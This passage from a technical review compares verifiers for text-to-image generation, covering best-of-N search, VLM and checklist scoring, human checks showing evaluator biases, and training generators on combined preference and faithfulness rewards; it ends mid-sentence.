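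The second counting question should get the answer "no", the kind of check that Ross and colleagues suggested. The image's score is its lowest score on any required detail. This rule is stricter than the geometric mean because strong answers to other questions can't even partly make up for the weakest one.

Fan and colleagues took pairs of images for the same prompt, one that passes GenEval and one that fails, and measured the fraction of pairs in which each verifier scored the passing image higher. Random guessing would give 0.50.

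| Verifier | Counting, preview | Position, preview | Counting, finished | Colors, finished | Position, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| VQAScore | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On finished images, both question-based verifiers did better than the preference models when the prompt was about counts or positions. All four performed similarly on colors. HPSv2.1 was nearly at chance on positions even on finished images, which matches the preference model's weak spatial results in Riise and colleagues' search.

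Two searches use these scores. The adaptive search runs one candidate to an early step and finishes it if its score is high enough. Otherwise it starts more candidates, scores their previews and finishes only the best. With eight candidates, a check at step 8 and 40 steps per image, this takes at most $8 \times 8 + 32 = 96$ steps, compared with 320 for best-of-8. The second search starts several candidates and discards the weaker ones at each check. On GenEval, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator, both searches were more accurate than best-of-8 with any other verifier and used less than half as much generator computation. Ordinary best-of-N with Keystone's score also beat best-of-N with the other verifiers at every N that Fan and colleagues tried.

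Fan and colleagues attribute most of this success to the model that answers the questions, not to splitting the prompt. They found that the separate questions helped mainly with position. Position is also where Keystone borrows most from its evaluator, GenEval. Keystone uses GenEval's rule for comparing boxes and takes its list of details to check from GenEval, so the 0.97 for finished images is a generous estimate of how well it recognizes positions.

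The advantage doesn't depend entirely on this overlap. When the open VLM Qwen3-VL-8B answered only the yes-or-no questions, both searches still beat best-of-N with every verifier at equal compute. The searches with Jev also beat the strongest other verifier on average across four generators and three benchmarks, including T2I-CompBench and GenAI-Bench. However, all the evaluators were automatic, and a search that starts from about eight candidates puts much less pressure on the checklist than a pool of 195 or 2,048 would.

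### A VLM that barely beats a random choice

Using a VLM doesn't guarantee a good choice. In Seo's test, Qwen3-VL-4B, which favored the first image, chose images that humans rated only 0.039 higher than a random choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Always picking the highest-rated image would have gained 0.199, and the table compares each verifier with that limit.

| Verifier | Gain over a random choice | Share of the possible gain |
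|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2 | −0.073 | below zero |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.039 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, vote over three orders | 0.065 | 33% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.069 | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.097 | 49% |

CLIP similarity, a much older and simpler score, slightly outperformed the 4B model even after the vote over three orders. CLIP scores each image separately, so their order can't affect it. The 4B model chose an image with a below-average rating for 36.3% of prompts, compared with 28.0% for CLIP and 43.1% for a random choice. Only the 8B model did better than CLIP, by 0.028.

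CLIP's good result conflicts with the human ratings in *GenAI-Bench*, where choosing images by CLIPScore hardly raised the ratings for DALL-E 3 and raised them only a little for SDXL. The difference may arise because Seo's pools mixed images from four generators of unequal quality, so a score could do better by favoring the better generators. Ordinary best-of-N is closer to *GenAI-Bench*, where all nine images came from the same generator and the verifier had to notice smaller differences.

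Compared with random choice, selecting images with CLIP cut the share of annotators who found a requested element missing by 0.113, but raised the share who saw a stereotype by 0.026. A smaller version of CLIP improved faithfulness almost as much without a detectable rise in stereotypes. As with the beauty model and the missing ring, improvement on one measure is weak evidence of improvement in qualities the verifier doesn't check.

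### The results side by side

The studies in the table below use different generators, prompts and scales, so only rows from the same study can be compared directly. Bhatnagar's human-checked best-of-16 study is an important addition because the human ratings in the table all come from pools of nine or fewer images.

| Study | Verifier | N | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GenAI-Bench* | VQAScore | 9 | Human ratings, 1 to 5 | +0.22 with DALL-E 3, +0.26 with SDXL |
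| *GenAI-Bench* | DSG | 9 | Human ratings, 1 to 5 | +0.09 with both |
| *GenAI-Bench* | PickScore | 9 | Human ratings, 1 to 5 | +0.06 with DALL-E 3, +0.17 with SDXL |
| Xie and colleagues | VLM trained on GenEval's labels | 2,048 | GenEval | 0.81 → 0.96 |
| Riise and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision | 195 | T2I-CompBench++ | Spatial 0.26 → 0.36, color 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Riise and colleagues | ImageReward | 195 | T2I-CompBench++ | Spatial 0.26 → 0.27, color 0.75 → 0.84 |
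| Rawal and colleagues | General VLM | As many as fit in the time limit | Several automatic scores | +6% to +14% on every score |
| Ma and colleagues | ImageReward | 96 | Gemini's ratings, 0 to 100 | 84.3 → 87.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Ensemble of three scores | 96 | Gemini's ratings, 0 to 100 | 84.3 → 88.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Separate questions, lowest answer counts | About 8, most of them unfinished | GenEval | Above best-of-8 with any other verifier, at under half the generator's computation |
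| Seo | Qwen3-VL-4B | 3 or 4 | Human ratings, 0 to 1 | +0.039 |
| Seo | CLIP similarity | 3 or 4 | Human ratings, 0 to 1 | +0.069 |
| Seo | Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 or 4 | Human ratings, 0 to 1 | +0.097 |

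## What people found when they checked the chosen images

Automatic evaluators graded most of the searches over large pools, and the VLMs among them may share the verifier's mistakes. To test this, Bhatnagar had people check the image that a VLM had chosen from 16 candidates for each of 398 prompts, and had two automatic evaluators grade the same images. The study was designed to test whether such a search can replace reinforcement learning, so it compares each chosen image with a single image from a generator trained that way.

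### Four verifiers with 16 candidates

The base generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The retrained generator was a public version of it, trained with a method called Flow-GRPO to score well on GenEval's detector. None of the 398 prompts appeared in that training, but all follow GenEval's wording. 258 are harder combinations of objects the detector can recognize, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects it can't recognize, such as a crown or a sunflower.

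Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the base generator's settings, the verifier, the pool of 16 and one main test in a time-stamped plan. An image counted as correct only if two evaluators passed it. One was the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each detail. The other was an object detector that followed GenEval's rules and used a separate model to classify colors.

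| Image | Known objects | New objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random image, base generator | 27.2% | 67.1% | 41.2% |
| Best-of-16 with PickScore | 31.7% | 73.9% | 46.5% |
| Best-of-16 with CLIPScore | 33.3% | 72.7% | 47.2% |
| Best-of-16 with a VLM, one question | 46.0% | 82.3% | 58.8% |
| Best-of-16 with a perfect choice | 67.0% | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| One random image, retrained generator | 54.6% | 92.8% | 68.0% |

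The VLM, InternVL3.5-8B with the VQAScore question, captured about half of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought, compared with 15% for PickScore and 17% for CLIPScore. On known objects, it beat the GenEval reward, which reached 43.2% as a verifier. With the retrained generator, using the VLM to choose the best of 16 images raised accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%.

In the main test, best-of-16 with the VLM scored 9.3 points below one image from the retrained generator. The search was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector alone, but 2.0 points ahead when scored by the VLM evaluator, a lead small enough to be chance. Because the two evaluators gave different results, Bhatnagar then asked people to decide.

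### The verdict of people

Three people who were not authors of the study labeled the images. For each image, they marked a short list of statements from its prompt, such as "the laptop is left of the pizza", as true or false. An image counted as correct if every statement was true. In the first check, the labelers judged two images per prompt, the VLM's choice from 16 and one random image from the retrained generator, without knowing which was which. They agreed on 98 of the 100 images that two of them labeled independently.

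The last two columns of the table give the share of images each evaluator passed, first for the VLM's choices and then for the retrained generator.

| Evaluator | Best-of-16 | Retrained generator | Difference | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | | |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
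| Both must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% |

The 5.5-point gap that people found has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.3. Because this check came after the main result, Bhatnagar ran a second one with newly sampled images and its own plan. The gap in that check was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 11.1. The two samples overlap because both come from the same stored images.

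The search did help. In a third check, people judged a random image from the base generator correct for 58.0% of prompts, about 12 or 13 points below the VLM's choice from 16 images. Labelers did better than the VLM when they searched themselves, finding a correct image for 79.1% of prompts after looking at no more than eight per prompt. That figure may be somewhat high, because one person judged each series and stopped at the first image that seemed right.

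### Why the VLM evaluator saw no gap

The VLM evaluator recognized correct images equally well whether the VLM verifier had chosen them or they came from the retrained generator. But it accepted 41 of the 118 wrong images that the verifier had chosen, and only 18 of the 96 wrong images from the generator.

These rates are enough to reproduce its scores:

$$0.704 \times 0.950 + 0.296 \times 0.347 = 0.771$$
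$$0.759 \times 0.950 + 0.241 \times 0.188 = 0.766$$

The first line is best-of-16 and the second is the retrained generator. If the evaluator had accepted 18.8% of the wrong images in both groups, it would have scored best-of-16 at 72.4%, and the measured gap would have been 4.2 points. The extra false passes among the chosen images erased that remaining gap.

In the second check the imbalance was larger, at 40.9% against 6.7%, and the VLM evaluator put best-of-16 ahead by 3.5 points. Bhatnagar raised the probability needed for a pass from 0.5 to 0.82, but the rates fell only to 40.0% and 5.6%.

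An invented example shows how selection can do this. Suppose that every image for a prompt is wrong. In 90% of them the mistake is obvious, and the evaluator accepts 5% of those. The other 10% have mistakes that most VLMs miss, and the evaluator accepts 60% of those. Overall, it accepts 10.5% of random images. But the verifier is also a VLM, and it gives its highest scores to the images whose mistakes most VLMs miss. A pool of 16 contains at least one such image 81% of the time, so the evaluator accepts about 50% of the images that best-of-16 returns. The evaluator is as accurate as before on each kind of image, but the search mostly returns the kind it judges worst. If its errors were unrelated to the verifier's, the rate would have stayed at 10.5%.

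The measured rates fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the two groups of wrong images come from different generators and partly from different prompts. Wrong images drawn at random from the base generator would make a cleaner comparison.

One possible cause is that InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both use a Qwen3 language model. Bhatnagar therefore repeated the grading with Idefics3-8B, which comes from another developer and uses a Llama language model, and with Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times as large as the original evaluator. These two models accepted 32% to 36% of the wrong chosen images and 8% to 18% of the wrong images from the retrained generator. The blind spot therefore also appears in a model from another family and in a larger model.

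Much of the difference concerns positions. On the 79 prompts that ask for one, such as a crown to the right of a sunflower, people rated the retrained generator 37 points ahead in one check and 39 in the other. The gap was only 6 and 10 points when Qwen3-VL-8B was the judge, and 16.5 points both times with Idefics3.

The same leniency could have inflated the VLM verifier's lead over PickScore, but not by much. The combined rule accepted 11.0% of the chosen images that were wrong, which adds about 3 points to the VLM verifier's score, compared with its 12-point lead. People never checked the images that PickScore or CLIPScore chose.

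Seo's human ratings are further evidence that agreement between two scorers means little if they share a weakness. When Qwen3-VL-4B agreed with SmolVLM2, which also favors images shown early, people rated the chosen image 0.060 below a random choice on a scale from 0 to 1. When it agreed with CLIP, which doesn't have this bias, they rated the chosen image 0.099 above random. When CLIP disagreed, they rated Qwen3-VL-4B's choice 0.018 below random.

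### Why the detector saw too large a gap

The detector erred by rejecting correct images, and it did this more often when the VLM had chosen them. It passed 89.7% of the correct images from the retrained generator but only 78.9% of those the VLM had chosen. Most of the difference came from prompts with colors, where the pass rates were 81.8% and 60.7%, respectively. On the other prompts, the two rates were within 5 points of each other.

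The detector classified colors with the same CLIP model used in the reward for the retrained generator, so reinforcement learning may have taught the generator to draw colors that this model classifies easily. To test this, Bhatnagar replaced CLIP with SigLIP, which the reward doesn't use. On prompts with colors, the difference fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. The shared model therefore explains only part of the bias. More generally, the generator may have learned colors that suit any check in which a model names the color of each detected object, but the study didn't test this. Object size doesn't explain the bias, because the retrained generator drew smaller objects, which are harder to detect.

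Each evaluator was therefore biased toward the method that had optimized a similar scorer. The evidence for this bias is stronger for the VLM. Averaged over both checks, the VLM understated the gap by 8.0 points (interval 4.6 to 11.6), while the detector overstated it by 4.5 points (interval 0.6 to 8.4). In the first check, only the VLM's error remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

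### When no candidate is right

On the 319 prompts that didn't specify a position, the VLM's choice from 16 of the original generator's images tied with a single image from the retrained generator. People rated the VLM's choice 2.2 points higher in one check and 1.6 points higher in the other, both within the margin of error. On prompts that specified how many of each of two kinds of object to show, the VLM's choice was 18 points ahead in both checks.

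Positions are harder because the base generator seldom draws them correctly. For 38 of the 79 position prompts, the labelers found no correct image among the first eight, so no verifier could have chosen one. Bhatnagar used the base generator to make 1,024 images for the test prompt "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", and people confirmed none of them as correct. The same happened with nine other prompts, seven of which also asked for a position.

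False passes do the most harm when few or no images in the pool are correct, because the search still returns the one with the highest score. This also explains how the VLM can rank candidates for position prompts well, as it did here, and still return many wrong images.

### Larger pools

Bhatnagar also looked for over-optimization, which would show up as accuracy rising and then falling as the pool grows. Over all 398 prompts, accuracy with the single-question VLM was still rising at 32 images, though it reached only 60.3% there. On the prompts with new objects, accuracy peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32, the only notable drop.

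The pools went up to 128 images for 156 hard prompts, on which at least one of the two generators got no more than 4 of 32 images right. Accuracy rose until about 120 images and then stayed level. At 128 images, the VLM chose a correct image for 30.9% of these prompts, although the pool contained one for 76.9%. A single image from the retrained generator was correct for 36.1%.

The search did little visible damage, but it stalled far below what the pool offered, as expected if false passes set a ceiling. However, these curves come from the two automatic evaluators, and people checked the VLM's choices only for searches of 16 images. If longer searches find more images that fool both the verifier and the VLM evaluator, the true curve could flatten earlier or turn down. The detector limits this risk because each image must also pass it.

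More sophisticated searches using the same computation did only slightly better than best-of-16. A variant of zero-order search chose a correct image for 60.6% of prompts, 1.8 percentage points more than best-of-16. A search that scored early previews of 32 candidates and finished generating the best four did equally well.

### Larger verifiers and separate questions

Bhatnagar tried other verifiers on the same stored images. For each verifier, the table shows by how many points best-of-16 trailed one image from the retrained generator.

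| Verifier | Both evaluators must pass | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, one question | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, one question | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, one question | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, one question | 11.4 | – |
| CLIP-FlanT5, one question | 13.9 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B combined with PickScore | 17.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, separate questions | – | 6.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B combined with Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 5.7 |

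Larger models did only slightly better, and the 38-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one. People were more favorable to the largest model. In the second check, they found its choices correct for 75.4% of prompts, compared with 71.1% for the 8-billion model choosing from the same images. Its remaining gap of 2.3 points could be due to chance. But that check used only one random pool per prompt. Under the combined rule, averaged over all possible pools of 16, the largest model is less than a point ahead of the smallest, so part of the advantage people saw may be luck.

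Adding PickScore to the VLM's score lowered the result by nearly 8 points. When the two scores are simply added, an image's attractiveness can make up for a wrong detail. Riise and colleagues had lost little by combining a VLM with ImageReward, but they used ImageReward only to break ties in the VLM's scores.

The VLM evaluator also served as the question-decomposition verifier, so it couldn't grade the images it chose, and only the detector graded them. The detector judged those images correct for 64.0% of prompts, compared with 60.8% for images chosen by the 8-billion-parameter model with one question. The retrained generator was still 6.4 points ahead (interval 2.7 to 10.1), though the detector's bias probably exaggerates the gap.

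This is a modest advantage for separate questions, and the comparison also changes the VLM. Using a single question, InternVL3.5-14B came within 0.3 points of the verifier that used separate questions.

People didn't check this verifier's choices. In the study by Yin and colleagues, people faulted 38% of the images that a question-decomposition verifier had passed without SHIP, but the average loss per detail was only 0.112. This would be expected if most of the faulty images were nearly correct. The study gives no human result for a single-question verifier.

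### Limits of the human checks

Two vision-language model researchers produced nearly all the labels in Bhatnagar's human checks, and most images have only one label. Every check used the same 398 prompts. These prompts follow the wording the retrained generator was trained on, so they may favor it. They also provide little evidence about results on the long, loosely worded prompts that real users write.

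The labels also cover only faithfulness. The labelers accepted any object that an ordinary viewer would recognize, so a chair with five legs could pass. As a rough check on appearance, Bhatnagar scored images from 1 to 10 with a beauty model. The VLM's choices, random images from the base generator and images from the retrained generator all averaged about 5.4, so by this measure the VLM's selection didn't make the images less attractive. But in the test by Hong and colleagues, a beauty model did worse than guessing at spotting broken images, so these scores can't show that the chosen images were coherent.

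### Counting results that depend on the evaluator

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* that VLM evaluators can mismeasure the difference between two generators even without a search. They used 2,280 images from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, with prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, such as chairs, or parts, such as dresser drawers. Five open VLMs graded the images under four sets of instructions, which varied in whether the VLM saw labeled examples and whether it could reject an image as uncountable.

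People scored Qwen-Image 25.4 points above FLUX.2. All 20 combinations of VLM and instructions gave a difference that was 7.5 to 25.0 points smaller. Some shrinkage is unavoidable because evaluators make mistakes. If an evaluator passes a share $t$ of correct images and a share $f$ of wrong ones for both generators, the reported difference is the true one multiplied by $t - f$. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, a gap of 25.4 points becomes 19. Any further shrinkage means the evaluator's pass rates for correct or wrong images differ between the two generators.

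A judge can have an overall average close to the human one and still understate the difference between generators. One setup with Gemma 4 came within 3 points of the human score over all images but measured a difference of only 0.4 points between the two generators. It had rejected enough correct images from one generator to balance the wrong images it accepted from the other.

Traffic lights caused much of the disagreement between VLMs and people. FLUX.2 often drew several signal heads on one pole, which the labeling rules excluded, but many VLMs counted the lights and passed the image. In a further test, people scored a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points above FLUX.2, while Qwen3.5-4B ranked FLUX.2 higher under all four sets of instructions. People also rank FLUX.2 higher when traffic lights are left out, so the disagreement over ranking depends on that one object and a strict rule about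 it.

Li and colleagues also tried TIFA-style questions, asking Qwen3.5-27B whether an image showed exactly three drawers, exactly four, and so on. It answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, but it accepted the right number and no other for only 90.4% of images, and for only 63.3% of dresser images. Two commercial models did no better on small parts. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets of a clover correctly in 59.9% of the valid images and Claude Opus 4.7 in 57.0%. Both tended to overcount, so a search for four-leaf clovers that used either as verifier could easily return one with three leaflets.

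For positions, the study compares asking a VLM one question about the whole prompt with asking it separate questions, first about whether each object is visible and then about their arrangement. The table shows how often each VLM agreed with a person on 390 images.

| VLM | One question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 74.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.9% | 95.1% |
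| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 95.4% |

Asking separate questions greatly improved Gemma 4 but made almost no difference to the others. The three Qwen models had little room to improve, at least on ordinary images. They still get 4% or 5% of cases wrong, and those cases would make up a larger share of the images chosen by a search through many candidates.

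## Stronger pressure: gradients and training

Best-of-N can only return images that its generator produces on its own. Suppose one image in 100,000 has a feature that fools the verifier, such as the words of the prompt written across the picture. The search can return such an image only if at least one of its N candidates has the feature, so the chance of returning one is at most N in 100,000. A pool of 2,048 images has about a 2% chance of containing one, and the pool would need about 69,000 images for a 50% chance.

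Reinforcement learning can get past this limit because every update changes the generator that produces the next images. If each update raised the odds of the feature by 5%, the feature would appear in half the images after about 236 updates, and training runs often last 1,000 or more. A trick learned on one prompt can also carry over to others, whereas a search starts over each time. Gradients can get past the limit too, because they show which small change to an image would raise its score fastest. A search that follows them can end at an image the generator would almost never produce.

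Training and gradient search often aim at the same target, a reweighted version of the original generator's output:

$$p_\lambda(y \mid c) \propto p(y \mid c)\, e^{\lambda V(y, c)}$$

Here $p(y \mid c)$ is the probability that the original generator draws image $y$ for prompt $c$, and a larger $\lambda$ means more pressure. Soft best-of-N uses the same exponential weights, but only within its pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that another variant, Best-of-Poisson, comes very close to this distribution when the scores are uniformly distributed. Sampling and training can therefore favor the same images, so training is a useful way to look for a verifier's weaknesses. But training results only suggest what a larger search would find, since the original generator might never draw the images that a trained one produces.

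### Rewriting the prompt

A search can also reach a wider range of images by changing the prompt, without gradients or training. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite a user's prompt over up to 30 rounds. In each round, the language model wrote five new prompts, and the generator made four images from each. DSG scored the images against the original prompt, and the language model was then given the best prompts so far with their scores. A full run used 150 prompts and 600 images.

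On 185 difficult prompts, the best version raised the average DSG score by up to 24.9 percentage points. However, 150 random paraphrases raised it by 22.2 points in the same setting, so most of the gain came from picking the highest-scoring version. DSG scores were used both to pick the versions and to evaluate them, so some of the gain may be the verifier's error.

For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", all the optimized prompts reached a DSG score of 100%, but the images still had the wrong number of teacups. A random search could lead to the same error, and it is unclear whether the error came from the questions or the VLM's answers. Mañas and colleagues warn that optimization could make such failures worse by finding prompts whose images satisfy the score "in an adversarial way".

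Rewriting the prompt produced images that plain sampling missed. Among 600 images from each method, the top-scoring images from the optimized prompts had higher DSG scores than the top-scoring images from the original prompt. The images also became more varied and FID stayed about the same, though some images changed in artistic style. Nobody rated the results by hand, and DSG used InstructBLIP, which is now an old VLM.

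### Editing the image

Another option is to repair an image instead of generating more. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai et al., 2026) uses a VLM as a critic that compares each image with the prompt and proposes a correction, which an editing model then makes. The critic can also go back to the previous image, start again or stop. For "a mouse hidden by a key", the first image showed a mouse holding a key, and three rounds of edits moved the mouse behind the key.

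The table compares the share of images with every concept right under this method and best-of-N, using ConceptMix prompts that combine seven concepts. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as critic and verifier, and a stronger VLM evaluated the results. Both methods made the same number of calls to the generator or editor, 16 for Qwen-Image and 12 for the others.

| Generator | Best-of-N | Two images, repeatedly edited |
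|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| Nano Banana | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 51.3% | 61.9% |

People also preferred the edited images. On 150 prompts from two benchmarks, they chose them 58.7% of the time, compared with 41.3% for best-of-N.

The edited images went through more rounds of VLM feedback without visible signs of verifier hacking. One likely reason is that successful edits raise the share of correct candidates, while best-of-N only chooses among the candidates it is given. This share is $p$ in the formula for a pass/fail verifier's ceiling. For the earlier hypothetical verifier, which passed 95% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones, raising $p$ from 5% to 20% would lift the ceiling from 33% to 70%.

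Long chains of edits eventually stopped improving results. In a test on Qwen-Image with prompts of five to seven concepts, 16 rounds on one image gave 69.2%, eight rounds on each of two images gave 69.6%, and generating 16 separate images gave 52.1%. Jaiswal and colleagues count only calls to the generator and editor, so these comparisons leave out the extra time the critic needs. The critic also can't request repairs for faults it doesn't detect, so those faults remain in the final image.

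### Following the gradient

Gradient search changes the picture while the generator is still drawing it. In its simplest form, each denoising step gets an extra push towards a higher score:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(z_i;\, t_i,\, c) + \eta\, \nabla_{z_i} V(\hat y(z_i),\, c)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary step. In the last term, $\hat y(z_i)$ is the predicted finished image, the gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction that raises the verifier's score fastest, and $\eta$ scales the move in that direction.

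*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, shows how steering a generator with gradients can go wrong. For each of 50 pairs of ImageNet classes, the generator received one class as its input while gradients from a preference model steered it towards a prompt for the other. The steering worked when the two classes were similar. For images steered from panda to lion, a classifier not used in the steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81.

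When the classes were further apart, the steered images still had a high HPSv2 score of 0.34, close to the score for images where the generator and the prompt had the same class. But two independent classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. Their ImageReward score was −0.71, compared with 0.30 for images with matching classes. In the feature space of the vision model DINOv2, the steered images were far from both classes, so the gradient had not simply left the original animal in place. Steering with PickScore produced the same pattern.

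Adding a classifier's judgment to the steering reward preserved the class better but lowered the preference score, which the study presents as a trade-off. It cautions that its four checks had similar pretraining and may therefore make the same errors. The setup was also harsh because the generator and the preference model were pulling towards different classes. An ordinary user gives both the same prompt, so the gradient doesn't need to push as far.

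Checking with a second preference model is a common precaution. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) does this with its steered images, on the reasoning that reward hacking would lower related scores.

The workshop study did not steer with a question-based verifier. VQAScore and Soft-TIFA can supply gradients because they use answer probabilities. A checklist that counts yes-or-no answers can't supply useful gradients, since a tiny change to an image usually leaves every answer the same. The lack of useful gradients protects the checklist from gradient search but not from reinforcement learning, which requires only the scores.

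### Training on one reward at a time

In the Arena-T2I Hard study, Ban and colleagues also used their checklists to train generators. For each prompt, the generator drew 24 images, and the training compared each image's reward $r_j$ with the others:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 24 rewards. Training makes images with a positive $A_j$ more likely and images with a negative $A_j$ less likely.

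Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on 10,000 prompts from real users, with one reward per run. After 1,000 steps with HPSv3 as the reward, the HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but the checklist score had fallen by about 14%, a clear loss of faithfulness to the prompts. Training on the checklist alone raised its own score by 8% but didn't raise HPSv3 or PickScore. The 33% and the 8% aren't comparable, because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary.

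The next table shows the effect of several rewards. The second column shows how often the VLM evaluator Gemini 3 Flash preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's on 1,000 new prompts. The other two show checklist scores on the 310 difficult prompts.

| Training reward | Preferred to the original, SD 3.5 | Checklist score, SD 3.5 | Checklist score, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
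| No training | – | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| PickScore | 52.2% | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| Four preference-based scorers together | 38.2% | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and checklist | 60.9% | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Combining four scorers gave little protection, probably because they all give attractive pictures higher scores. But preference rewards didn't always reduce faithfulness. HPSv3 lowered the checklist score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and raised it for FLUX.1-dev, so the effect depends on the generator as well as the reward.

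### Combining preference and faithfulness

Adding the two rewards together raises a problem of scale. Suppose that, among the 24 images for a prompt, preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and checklist scores one of 0.1. An image one standard deviation above average gains 2 points for preference but only 0.1 for faithfulness, so the sum almost ignores the checklist. Ban and colleagues therefore divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them:

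$$A_j = \frac{r_j^{\text{pref}} - \mu^{\text{pref}}}{\sigma^{\text{pref}}} + \frac{r_j^{\text{check}} - \mu^{\text{check}}}{\sigma^{\text{check}}}$$

Training FLUX.1-dev on the checklist and PickScore together for 1,250 steps raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by only 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%, while training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Adding PickScore therefore seems to have helped the generator satisfy the checklist.

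The separate scaling contributed less than these results suggest. In a direct comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the evaluator preferred separate scaling to a plain sum of the two rewards in only 51.3% of cases, and that advantage came from appearance. On faithfulness, the plain sum won 57.2% of the comparisons that could be sorted by this criterion. Most of the benefit probably came from using both rewards.

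People preferred the combined version in 64.1% of 1,899 comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 and five other trained versions. Against the original alone, it won 55.9% of 760 votes. It won 63.0% against the version trained on HPSv3 and 56.2% against the one trained on PickScore.

The generator also did worse when trained without the checklist's rule that a missing object fails all questions about it, winning only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version. Using the same fifteen general questions for every prompt also worked less well than writing questions for each prompt. In another run, questions about lighting, composition and rendering replaced PickScore, a model trained on human choices. That version was more faithful than the one trained with PickScore but lost slightly overall, so PickScore was the better judge of appearance here. The run with questions also took about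 ten times the computation.

### When the checklist rewards clutter

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to stronger generators, mainly FLUX.2-dev. It used either PickScore or a new preference model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare images. Training on either preference model alone kept raising that model's score, but image quality soon leveled off and then declined. The images also left out more and more of what the prompts described.

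Training on the faithfulness checklist alone did even worse. A VLM evaluator preferred the resulting images to the original generator's only 36.6% of the time. The images lost detail and sometimes dropped the requested style or scenery. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a checklist can fail as an objective. In principle, the checklist covered style and scenery too, but training raised the score without preserving the picture as a whole.

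Combining preference and faithfulness worked much better, but it created a new fault. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. A question about whether the image shows toys is easier to pass with a solid horse than with a shape in steam. Clutter doesn't raise a checklist score by itself, but it can if it makes a requested object easier to recognize.

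Ban and colleagues responded with a second checklist of constraint questions about what should be absent. The questions cover whether the background is as plain as requested, whether the style is right, and whether the image is free of prominent additions. A "yes" answer always means that the image complies. A language model wrote 26,213 of these questions for the 10,000 training prompts.

Some additions are acceptable, however. A user who asks for "cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, unlike one who asks for a spaceship "with no background". A language model therefore sorted the prompts into strict, neutral and open ones, and training applied the constraint questions only to the strict ones, about 31% of the total. On 400 test prompts, the language model agreed with two of the researchers 89.5% of the time about whether a prompt was strict. When the constraint questions applied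 to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless scenery, in one case leaving a blank white background.

### Detectors that can only take reward away

An inspection of 205 failures then revealed two more faults in the trained generator. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs even when the prompt specified an illustration style. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector question for each fault. The text detector checks a single image. The photograph detector compares the new picture with one from the original generator to determine which is more photorealistic, using both orders to cancel position bias. It applies only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

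Counting a clean result as one more reward would create another score to exploit. A dull picture without any text would earn points just for having no garbled text. The method instead uses the detectors as vetoes on the preference reward. Let $z$ be an image's preference reward after scaling, so that 0 is average, and let $v$ be 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

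$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0).$$

If the detector finds garbled text in an image with a preference reward of 1.5, the reward drops to 0. A reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5, and an image without a detected fault keeps whatever it had. The total is then

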